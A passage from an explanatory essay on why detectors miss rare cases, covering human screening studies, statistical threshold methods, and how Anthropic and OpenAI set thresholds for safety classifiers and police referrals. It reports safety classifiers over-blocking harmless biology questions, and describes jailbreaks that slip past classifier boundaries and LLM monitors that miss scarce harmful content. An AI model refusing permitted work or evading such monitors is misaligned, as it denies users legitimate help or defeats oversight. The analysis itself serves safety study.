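Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the effect but not all of it. Some of their statistical models fit the data almost equally well, and they didn't vary how much people's minds wandered, so their study can't establish cause as firmly as an experiment that did. Mind wandering alone is also hard to reconcile with the response times, because people gave up on empty displays faster when targets were rare but slower when their minds wandered.

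Feedback and boredom may both contribute, to degrees that depend on the work, and they need different remedies. Shorter shifts might help a bored reader, but they wouldn't change the threshold of an attentive reader who has learned that flags are almost always wrong.

#### Changing what readers expect

Making people believe they miss more cases than they do can counter the effect. Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to examine 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. After each block of trials, the researchers told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than people who got no feedback. They were no better at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without, so the false feedback had only lowered their threshold for reporting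 a cancer.

In a second experiment, people received false feedback about both kinds of error. False alarms increased, and misses didn't fall. In further experiments, signing a pledge to do their best reduced the effect when people searched for letters but not when they searched for cancers. Explaining the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers.

A clinic could hardly lie to its staff about their errors for long. It could instead give them a short burst of practice with common targets and accurate feedback, followed by normal work without feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite studies by Wolfe and colleagues in which the lower threshold from such practice carried over to later searches for rare targets.

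Software that helps people read scans also changes what they expect. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this with students who looked for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. The simulated software showed an alert on 20 of the 30 cancers and on 90 of the 270 healthy scans. An alert therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 2 and was right 18% of the time.

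Patterson and Kunar varied the wording of the alert ("Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely") and whether the software labelled scans without an alert as clear. Students relied too much on the software in every version, making more errors when it was wrong. They missed fewer cancers when the alert said "Cancer Present" and when scans without an alert had no label. The researchers had expected the "clear" label to discourage a thorough search. If crisis workers react like these students, a clinic should avoid marking unflagged messages as safe. Trained radiologists may react differently, and the cancers in the study were simulated.

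### Language models and scarce targets

Language models can also be more likely to miss harmful material when it is scarce. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025). They gave each model prompts made of numbered social media posts and asked it to list the numbers of the toxic, offensive or hateful ones. The prompts ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the harmful share ranged from 5% to 50%.

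In prompts of the same length, the models found a smaller share of the harmful posts when fewer posts were harmful. They also found fewer when the researchers added harmless posts and kept the number of harmful ones fixed. If the models had judged each post independently, they would have found the same share each time.

*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) examined language models that look for hidden manipulation in other models' answers, and used Bayes' rule to calculate how their precision would fall at low base rates. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same at every base rate. If a model reads many items together and misses a larger share of the harmful ones when they are scarce, its real performance could be worse than calculated.

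When Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave models one post at a time, the models caught 70% to 98% of the harmful posts but also flagged many harmless ones. On the hate-speech data, Llama-3 classified 71% of posts as harmful when the true share was 38%. When it read many posts in one long prompt, it flagged a share much closer to the true one, but it often picked the wrong posts. The researchers suggest that reading posts together helps a model estimate how many are harmful but not identify which ones.

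The test is limited because all three models are small and date from 2024, and the random mixtures of posts didn't read like real conversations. The models were also instructed to leave out any post they were unsure about, which makes misses more likely in every condition.

#### Newer studies of context

More recent studies confirm that other items in a prompt affect a model's judgement, although they don't repeat this test. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, put the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25. Changing the batch altered 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and student answers with five small open-weight models, and 6% to 15% with four larger ones. AUROC hardly changed, so a developer who checked only average performance wouldn't have noticed the changed decisions. Xie and Alanwar didn't vary how common harmful comments were, but they cite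 a 2024 study in which GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches.

A model's own earlier answers can also affect its later judgments. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on code review, content moderation and judging meals. Each model judged an item either alone or after a series of earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers changed the most common verdict in about 15% of comparisons, and five of them had about as much effect as fifty. The paper's scoring formula and its written interpretation are inconsistent about the direction of the shift, so the result doesn't establish that a long run of "no" makes the next "no" more likely.

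Other work suggests that earlier cases can shift later judgments in either direction. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 models tended to rate documents as less relevant after highly relevant ones. A model that behaved this way in a safety screen would be stricter with a borderline message after a run of harmless ones, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, gave three small open-weight models a tool that failed between 20% and 0.01% of the time. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest at a 5% failure rate, at about 28 words, and shrank to 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. The pattern was different when Mao asked for explanations later or not at all. The study measured how much the models wrote, which is only loosely related to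 whether they would notice a failure. Random sampling produced no failures at the three lowest rates, so Mao had to run extra trials in which the tool was guaranteed to fail.

#### Rare cases in training data

Models can carry expectations from training into a prompt that contains a single case. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) showed medical images to models that can read pictures and text. Ten of them averaged 73% accuracy on typical anatomy but 34% on rare variants. On 41% to 69% of the rare images, they gave the answer that would have been correct for typical anatomy. Three medical students scored 91% on typical images and 83% on rare ones, so people with medical training could see most of the rare variants.

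When a model judges messages one at a time, other messages no longer influence it, but its training still does. This approach also costs more, although Xie and Alanwar note that developers can avoid most of the extra cost by storing the shared instructions instead of reprocessing them for each item. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results suggest that single-item judgements would catch more emergencies but raise many more false alarms. A clinic that switched to them would have to choose its threshold again, using messages the model had judged one at a time.

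## Fixed limits on the miss rate

A screen that keeps re-estimating its base rate can drift towards catching almost nothing without anyone deciding to protect patients less. A clinic can prevent this by first deciding what share of emergencies it is prepared to miss, then choosing the threshold that raises the fewest false alarms within that limit. This calculation doesn't use the base rate, so a wrong or outdated estimate can't weaken the screen. But the clinic will still have to handle about as many false alarms when emergencies become rarer.

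### The Neyman–Pearson problem

Let a be the highest miss rate the clinic will accept. Its problem is then to

minimise the false-alarm rate, subject to miss rate ≤ a

This is called *Neyman–Pearson classification*, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved the equivalent problem for statistical tests. In papers on the subject, "type I" means the error being limited, whichever class it concerns, although elsewhere the term usually means a false alarm.

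For a fixed miss rate a, the rule with the fewest false alarms flags every message whose likelihood ratio is above a cut-off C, chosen so that the miss rate is exactly a. Any other rule with the same miss rate lets some messages above C pass and flags some below C instead. There are more ordinary messages per emergency below C than above it, so this swap adds false alarms.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, compare this rule with the one that makes the fewest errors:

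fewest errors: flag when likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate) / base rate

miss-rate limit: flag when likelihood ratio > C

C depends only on how scores are distributed within each class. It therefore stays the same under label shift, in which base rates change but the distribution of cases within each class does not.

In the message screen, emergencies have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 − 1.645 = 0.355 therefore misses 5% of emergencies and flags 36% of ordinary messages, whatever the base rate. Limiting misses to 1% lowers the threshold to −0.33, which flags 63% of ordinary messages.

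### Setting the threshold from past emergencies

A real clinic doesn't know the two curves. It could set the threshold so that 5% of a sample of past emergencies score below it, but this often fails. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried it on two bell curves with the same overlap as the message screen's. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, and only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true error rate within the 5% limit, because the lowest scores in a sample are too high about as often as they are too low.

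Reusing the training data makes this worse. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) shows that classifiers tuned to 95% sensitivity on their own training data average less than 95% on new data, because they also fit chance features of the sample.

The procedure that Tong, Feng and Li propose avoids both problems. Applied to misses, it has four steps:

1. Set aside n emergencies that play no part in training the software.
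2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Consider putting the threshold at the k-th lowest score, which leaves k − 1 of the n emergencies unflagged.
4. Choose the largest k for which the chance of breaking the limit is at most d, a small tolerance such as 5%.

The threshold breaks the limit only if fewer than k of the n emergencies come from the lowest-scoring share a of all emergencies. Each one does so with probability a, so the chance of breaking the limit is the binomial probability of k − 1 or fewer:

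sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of (n choose j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j)

The most cautious choice is k = 1, which puts the threshold at the lowest score of all. It breaks the limit only if none of the n emergencies comes from the lowest-scoring share a, which has probability (1 − a)^n. If even that is more than d, there are too few emergencies to support the limit. The minimum sample is therefore the smallest n for which

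(1 − a)^n ≤ d, or n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − a)

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a 5% limit, the clinic needs 59 emergencies with no misses, because 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. For a 1% limit, it needs 299.

With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be set very cautiously. The table shows the message screen with a 5% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

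| Emergencies held out | Most that can go unflagged | Typical false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 61% |
| 100 | 1 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 41% |
| Curves known exactly | – | 36% |

If one message in 10,000 is an emergency, finding 299 emergencies means labelling about 3 million messages, which takes 150,000 hours at three minutes each. The clinic can't save time by using only emergencies that the software has flagged, because that sample would leave out the ones it missed.

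Many datasets are too small for these limits. Tong, Xia and colleagues mention a well-known dataset of 181 lung cancer patients, of whom 31 had the rarer type, mesothelioma. A 5% limit would need 59 held-out mesothelioma cases. For such datasets they propose calculating the threshold from a fitted bell curve, which requires no minimum sample size. But the result depends on the curve's lower tail, where a small dataset has hardly any cases to check it against. For example, a few calmly worded questions about an overdose could score far below other emergencies and push the miss rate above the limit while barely changing the fitted curve.

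Tong, Feng and Li applied their procedure to 6,365 historical records from a project that warns of mass killings by states. Only 60 of the records preceded a mass killing, and the procedure holds out half of those, which left too few to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. They suggest a limit of 20% at 90% confidence, using the best of three methods, for analysts who can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other records.

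A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. Huang distinguishes methods that keep the miss rate within the limit with high probability from those that do so only on average. Setting the threshold at the lowest of n emergency scores gives an average miss rate of 1/(n + 1), so 19 emergencies are enough for an average of 5%. But a clinic sets its threshold from one sample, and with 19 emergencies it has a 38% chance (0.95^19) of exceeding the 5% limit.

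### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives each case a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. The set includes every label that fits the case well enough, based on a threshold calculated from held-out cases. In the ordinary version, all classes share one threshold, and the sets contain the true label in a chosen percentage of cases on average, such as 90%.

A rare class hardly affects how often a system includes the right label on average. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, a system could include the right label for 90.09% of ordinary messages and for no emergencies, and still reach 90% overall. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured this effect at a 90% target on collections of chemical compounds. They then set a separate threshold for each class, using only held-out cases of that class.

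| Rare class | Share of compounds | True label included, shared threshold | True label included, separate thresholds | Average labels per compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not enter the brain | 23% | 65% | 90% | 1.05, then 1.26 |
| Triggers a stress response in cells | 16% | 39% | 89% | 1.12, then 1.49 |
| Failed clinical trials because of toxicity | 8% | 4% | 95% | 0.99, then 1.75 |

Separate thresholds restored coverage of the rare class, but compounds in the last row received an average of 1.75 of the two possible labels. Most of them got both labels, which is not a useful answer. The figures in that row are also rough because each test set held only about 28 toxic compounds.

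If a screen flags a message whenever "emergency" is in its set, separate calibration is the same as the procedure above, but with the weaker, average guarantee. It also needs at least 19 cases for a 5% limit. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains that with fewer cases, the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every label. The screen would then flag every message. Some other methods use the shared threshold instead, which brings back the original neglect of rare cases.

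The shortage is worst for software that sorts cases into many categories. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) report that the typical species in a large collection of wildlife photographs has only two held-out examples. For a category with none, they estimate a threshold from its position inside the trained classifier, since categories close to others are easier to confuse. This raised coverage of the worst-covered category by 5.8 percentage points on a standard set of photographs with 1,000 categories, but brought no gain on the wildlife collection. The method also guarantees only overall coverage, so a clinic couldn't use it to certify a limit for a new kind of emergency.

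*Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) offers a compromise, which is to guarantee how often the right label is included on average, with every class counting equally. With two classes, a screen can meet a 90% average by including the right label for all ordinary messages but only 80% of emergencies.

### An "undecided" answer

A limit on the miss rate does not limit false alarms. No single threshold on the clinic's message screen could keep both error rates at or below 10%, because missing at most 10% of emergencies means flagging 24% of ordinary messages.

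The method in Rava and Gang's *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) flags cases above an upper threshold, clears cases below a lower one and leaves those in between undecided. It limits both error rates, counting only decided cases, and chooses the thresholds that leave as few cases undecided as possible within those limits. Because it calculates each error rate within one class, the guarantee still holds under label shift. The guarantee depends on the distribution of cases within each class staying the same, and the method needs held-out cases of both classes.

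One of their simulations used bell curves two standard deviations apart, like the message screen's. With both limits at 10% and 500 held-out cases per class, the method left 42% of cases undecided. An ideal rule that knew the curves would have left 19%. On the Florida data used to study COMPAS, the method left 64% of cases undecided with both limits at 25%, and 96% with both at 20%. Rearrest was common in these data, so the cases were left undecided because the evidence was weak, not because rearrest was rare.

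For a clinic, the guarantee has a serious gap because an undecided emergency doesn't count as a miss. Under the ideal rule, the message screen would wrongly clear 8% of emergencies and leave another 19% undecided. If nobody read the undecided messages, 27% of people in danger would get no response, even though the screen met its 10% limit. If staff read them all, the result would be the same as with a single threshold of 0.6, which flags 27% of ordinary messages. With the undecided answer, staff can see which cases are doubtful, but they have to read just as many messages.

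### Changed classes and wrong labels

All these guarantees assume that future emergencies resemble the held-out ones. If patients started using unfamiliar expressions and the average emergency score fell from 2 to 1, a threshold of 0.355 would miss 26% of emergencies instead of 5%. The clinic would have to collect new emergency cases and set the threshold again.

Older data can reduce the number of new cases needed. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, developed a method for settings where both classes may have changed. It keeps the classifiers that do well on the few new cases and uses the older data to choose among them. If the older data are unhelpful, the method does about as well as it would with the new cases alone.

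Kalan and colleagues tested their method on detecting heavy rain, with 40 cases of each class from a new location and a 10% limit on the error for one class. When data from another location were informative, that error stayed close to 10%, while a model trained only on the 80 new cases exceeded the limit by more. The formal guarantee allows the error to exceed the limit by a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of new cases in the limited class. For 40 cases, 1/√n is 0.16, which is larger than the 10% limit, so the guarantee offers little assurance. Kalan and colleagues also expect the limited class to be the common one. To limit missed emergencies, a clinic would have to swap the classes, and n would then be the number of emergencies.

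Wrong labels can make the threshold for a fixed miss rate too low or too high. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, cite an estimate that about 5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. Suppose half of the clinic's labelled "emergencies" are really ordinary messages, which can happen if staff mislabel one ordinary message in 1,000. A threshold meant to miss 5% of the labelled emergencies would then flag about 90% of ordinary messages. It is more dangerous if staff tend to label subtle emergencies as ordinary, because the held-out sample then contains only the obvious ones and the threshold ends up too high.

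Zhang and colleagues' method estimates labelling errors from the data and corrects for them, but it assumes that the chance of mislabelling a case depends only on its true class. Subtle emergencies violate that assumption because they are more likely to be mislabelled than obvious ones.

### Minimax thresholds

The *minimax* rule also does without a known base rate, but it needs costs. It picks the threshold whose expected cost is lowest at whatever base rate is worst for it. For a fixed threshold, as *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) notes, expected cost is a straight line in the base rate. It runs from the false-alarm rate times C_FA, when no message is an emergency, to the miss rate times C_miss, when every message is. The worst case is whichever end is higher. Lowering the threshold raises the first end and lowers the second, so the worst case is mildest when they are equal:

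miss rate × C_miss = false-alarm rate × C_FA

For this reason, *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) also calls it an equalizer rule. With equal costs, the message screen's minimax threshold is 1, where both error rates are 16%. With a cost ratio of 1,000, the threshold is −1.13, and the screen misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000 but flags 87% of ordinary messages. That threshold would be optimal if one message in 15 were an emergency.

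No clinic expects that many, so it makes sense to restrict the rule to plausible base rates. In *Minimax Classifier with Box Constraint on the Priors*, Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2020) have experts set bounds on the base rate, then design the classifier for the least favourable rate within them. If experts at the clinic put the rate between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, the least favourable rate is one in 1,000. The threshold is then 1, and the screen catches 84% of emergencies. The result now depends on the experts' upper bound, and if the rate surged above it, the clinic would be less prepared than it intended to be.

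### The same burden for a shrinking benefit

As cases become rarer, a fixed limit keeps the number of false alarms almost constant while the number of people helped falls towards zero. The table shows the message screen with a 5% limit, assuming the clinic knows the two curves. The last column gives the cost ratio at which the cost rule would produce the same threshold.

| Base rate | Emergencies found per million messages | False alarms per million | Hours of reading per emergency found | Implied cost ratio |
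|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 361,000 | 19 | 3,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 361,000 | 190 | 36,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 361,000 | 1,900 | 363,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 361,000 | 19,000 | 3.6 million |

Suppose again that every 5,000 hours of the clinic's other work save one life. At one emergency per million messages, finding one person in an emergency would take time that could have saved nearly four others. The limit would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if every emergency were fatal unless someone read the message, and reading it always prevented the death.

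Defenders of fixed limits point out that the costs in such calculations are often unknown. Huang notes that harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to measure precisely. Tong, Xia and colleagues recommend limits when people can't agree on costs, or when weighing costs against benefits would be morally unacceptable, and they give medical diagnosis as an example. A limit is also easier to explain and audit than a cost ratio. But whoever chooses 5% over 1% or 20% is still comparing harms, and in the table the same 5% limit implies cost ratios that vary a thousandfold. Not knowing the exact ratio is a good reason to avoid false precision, but a ratio of 3.6 million is implausible under any reasonable estimate of what staff time is worth.

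Uncertainty about base rates is a better argument for a fixed limit. Suppose a clinic follows the cost rule at one emergency per 100,000 messages, with a cost ratio of 1,000. If a disaster made emergencies a hundred times more common, the clinic would catch only about 10% of them. With a 5% limit on the miss rate, it would catch 95% from the first day. But this argument only justifies extra protection in proportion to the chance of a surge. If that chance is one in ten, following the cost rule would mean catching about 46% of emergencies, with a small fraction of the false alarms that the 5% limit would produce.

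The moral argument is that each patient in danger has a right to a definite level of care. This argument depends on neither kind of ignorance. It can justify a limit that the cost rule would reject, but only as long as reviewing false alarms doesn't take workers away from other patients in danger.

A single limit also protects an individual right poorly, because it only limits the average miss rate across all emergencies. If 2% of emergencies are calm questions about an overdose, a screen could miss all of them and still meet a 5% limit. Checking a separate 5% limit for these questions would take 59 held-out examples. If one message in 10,000 is an emergency, the clinic would need to label about 30 million randomly chosen messages to find that many.

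### A lower bound on the assumed base rate

The clinic could instead keep the cost rule but set a minimum base rate for emergencies, and use that minimum whenever its own estimate is lower. This also prevents it from using a base rate of zero, at which no evidence could raise an alarm. The table gives sensitivity, with false alarms per million messages in brackets, assuming a cost ratio of 1,000 and correct estimates.

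| True base rate | Cost rule alone | With a floor of 1 in 10,000 | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 84% (158,500) | 84% (158,500) | 95% (361,000) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 44% (15,700) | 44% (15,700) | 95% (361,000) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% (480) | 44% (15,700) | 95% (361,000) |

Below the floor, the screen behaves as if it had a fixed limit of 56% on its miss rate. Above the floor, protection increases as emergencies become more common, provided the clinic notices the change in frequency. The objection to fixed limits still applies below the floor, but it is weaker because, at one emergency per million messages, workers would spend about 1,800 hours on each emergency found, compared with 19,000 under the 5% limit.

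A floor doesn't require dozens of held-out emergencies, so a small clinic can adopt one immediately. But it constrains only the base rate the clinic assumes. If the software's probabilities are wrong, or patients start to describe danger in unfamiliar words, sensitivity can fall well below 44% even with the floor. The clinic would again need a sample of real emergencies to detect that drop.

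## Threshold decisions in deployed AI services

The clinic could compare thresholds because it knew its miss rate at each one. Companies that run AI services for the public have to choose without that knowledge, while users, governments and the press put conflicting pressure on them. Three examples from 2026 are Anthropic's limits on biology questions, OpenAI's criteria for reporting users to the police, and the advice OpenAI's ChatGPT Health gives about emergencies. In each example, it matters how rare the dangerous cases are, who suffers from each kind of error, what moved the threshold, and whether anyone published the miss rate.

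### Biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request. If one detects a topic that could help someone build a weapon, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic applied this fallback to most requests about biology and chemistry, and acknowledged that the safeguards were too broad. It preferred to release the model quickly with many false alarms than to wait until there were fewer.

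Anthropic had reasons to fear missing a dangerous case. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model without safeguards could probably help expert teams develop new biological weapons. Even with safeguards, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from such weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model.

Harmful and harmless biology are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and their questions might have looked much like those of someone planning a poisoning.

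#### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses cybersecurity as an example to explain how the company sets its thresholds. Requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in the middle. A classifier that aimed to block only the ambiguous and harmful requests would let some harmful ones through by mistake. Anthropic therefore moves the boundary towards the harmless end, so that the classifier also blocks a group of probably harmless requests, called the *safety margin*. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much wider than in any previous launch.

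Under the cost rule, a wide safety margin is a low threshold. If a classifier blocked every request with at least a one-in-100,000 chance of being harmful, Anthropic would be treating a miss as about 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure is invented because the company's announcements describe the margin only in words and diagrams. The margin also helps against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts worded to trick the safeguards. A jailbreak that slips just past the boundary gets answers only to requests that are probably harmless.

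A low threshold is easier to justify when a false alarm does little harm. In Anthropic's own apps, a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer from a capable model. Developers who connect to Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

#### Complaints about false alarms

Users noticed the false alarms immediately. The day after launch, even asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally.

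In an anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, which were drawn equally from eight subjects. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, nine in chemistry and eight in medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small and covered only one point in time, but its biology result fits Anthropic's guidance in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, where Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers to expect fallback on every topic related to biology.

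Anthropic reported at launch that all its safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is compatible with the exam results, because most sessions had nothing to do with biology. The average doesn't show how disproportionately false alarms affected biology students, doctors and researchers. They also affected people who test AI models. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out which answers had come from the weaker model.

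Users later bore some of the financial cost too. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that the classifiers blocked before any answer began. By the autumn it was charging for biology requests blocked this way, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* justifies this by listing biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

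#### The August update

In early August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now explain lab results and help with school biology, but Anthropic continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

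An 85% fall in fallbacks can mean very different things for safety. The message screen shows why, if harmful requests take the place of emergencies. With its threshold at 1, it wrongly flags 15.9% of harmless cases. There are two ways to reduce that by 85%:

| | Distance between the means | Threshold | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 84% | 15.9% |
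| Higher threshold, same classifier | 2 | 1.98 | 51% | 2.4% |
| Better classifier | 2.98 | 1.98 | 84% | 2.4% |

Users would see the same improvement in both cases, but a higher threshold alone would let through three times as many harmful requests as before. Anthropic's description suggests that much of the real improvement came from a better classifier. The company also said it had checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either good or bad ends). But it gave no miss rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced protection, or by how much.

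The later release of Fable 5.1 suggests that a company can reduce false alarms without giving up caution. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers because the new model was better at hacking, yet the model's safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

Miss rates are hard to measure partly because even a detected case may have no clear label. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described operations that the company had disrupted since December. Five of the case studies concerned biology. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that users had tried to hide the purpose of their research. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the work was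 legitimate or nefarious. None of the biology cases involved Fable 5, which is encouraging, but the report could only cover misuse that Anthropic had found.

#### How rare dangerous requests are

Neither the launch announcement nor the August one gives a base rate for harmful biology requests, but an earlier mistake gives some indication of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on conversations with the contractors who help train its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

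Anthropic later used a Claude model to search everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

This suggests that dangerous requests are very rare, but contractors aren't typical users and the search may have missed some. The number of people also matters more than the number of exchanges, because one attacker can write thousands of messages. If a perfect search found no attackers among 50,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 17,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with ten million users would have about 600 attackers.

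Vetting users can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic is opening less restricted access to life scientists whose identity and work it has checked. Misuse should be rarer among them, so Anthropic can block fewer of their requests. But vetting can fail. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the firms that supplied its contractors.

### OpenAI's criteria for telling the police

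Wrongly reporting a user to the police can do them far more harm than wrongly giving them a weaker model's answer. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking the company's rules. Human reviewers banned the account and considered reporting its owner to the police, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence and did not report them. In February 2026, the owner carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

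OpenAI's vice president of global policy set out these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month (O'Leary, 2026). The software correctly flagged the account, and the decision not to report it came at the second stage, when people applied the criteria for a referral. The first stage also had a miss, because OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return but discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. Nobody can know whether a police report in June would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

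#### Looser criteria

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Requiring several such details can exclude most real threats. If each detail appeared in half of dangerous conversations, independently of the others, only one dangerous conversation in eight would contain all three.

OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months before the letter, so the shooting wasn't the only cause of the change. After meeting Canadian ministers, the company promised to strengthen the criteria further and to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

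OpenAI also says in the letter that it would refer the same account if it discovered it now. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because it is easy to write a criterion that covers a known case. The harder test is how many harmless people the new criterion would also cover, which depends on how many other accounts looked like this one.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process as it stood in April. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. Cases with signs of serious harm go to deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Staff may struggle to keep up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team with millions of messages to review. A lower threshold for the software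 could just lengthen their queue.

#### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. OpenAI didn't say how this compared with earlier quarters, which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It gives exact numbers in some other areas. For example, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of the year.

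OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals amount to about one per million users at most. If it had 500 million harmless users and wrongly reported just one in 100,000 of them, the police would receive 5,000 mistaken reports. OpenAI's actual process is clearly far more selective, but no one can tell from the total how many of the 200 people were dangerous, and violence is especially hard to predict with high precision.

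One referral concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and banned from approaching his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

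The case may be a murder prevented or a serious injustice, and Rijo's account doesn't show which. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators lacked context that could support either reading. OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions, but a successful appeal can only restore a user's access, not undo weeks in jail.

Privacy would remain a concern even if every referral were correct. To find 200 people, software has to examine everyone's conversations, and reviewers read some of them. People use ChatGPT to write fiction, express anger and describe violent thoughts they would never act on. If they expect a stranger to read these conversations and perhaps call the police, some will stop confiding in it, possibly including people it could have persuaded to seek help. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user data and tries to balance safety against privacy and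 other civil liberties.

These objections become stronger as the threshold falls, because each additional real threat caught comes with more reports about harmless people. They don't rule out reporting altogether, since a detailed plan to kill a particular child is strong evidence of grave danger, and the child has no say in the parent's privacy settings. But the objections are good reasons to send investigators the whole conversation and to check afterwards whether each report was justified.

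OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to any particular metrics. OpenAI should be able to estimate the precision of its referrals if police share what they find. Estimating a miss rate would be much harder, because OpenAI would have to know which attackers had used ChatGPT, including those whose accounts nobody has connected to them.

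### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to answer health questions, including how urgently someone should see a doctor. Outside researchers used test cases to measure how often it missed emergencies. A missed emergency harms the patient. A false alarm wastes a patient's time and money and takes up staff and space in an emergency department.

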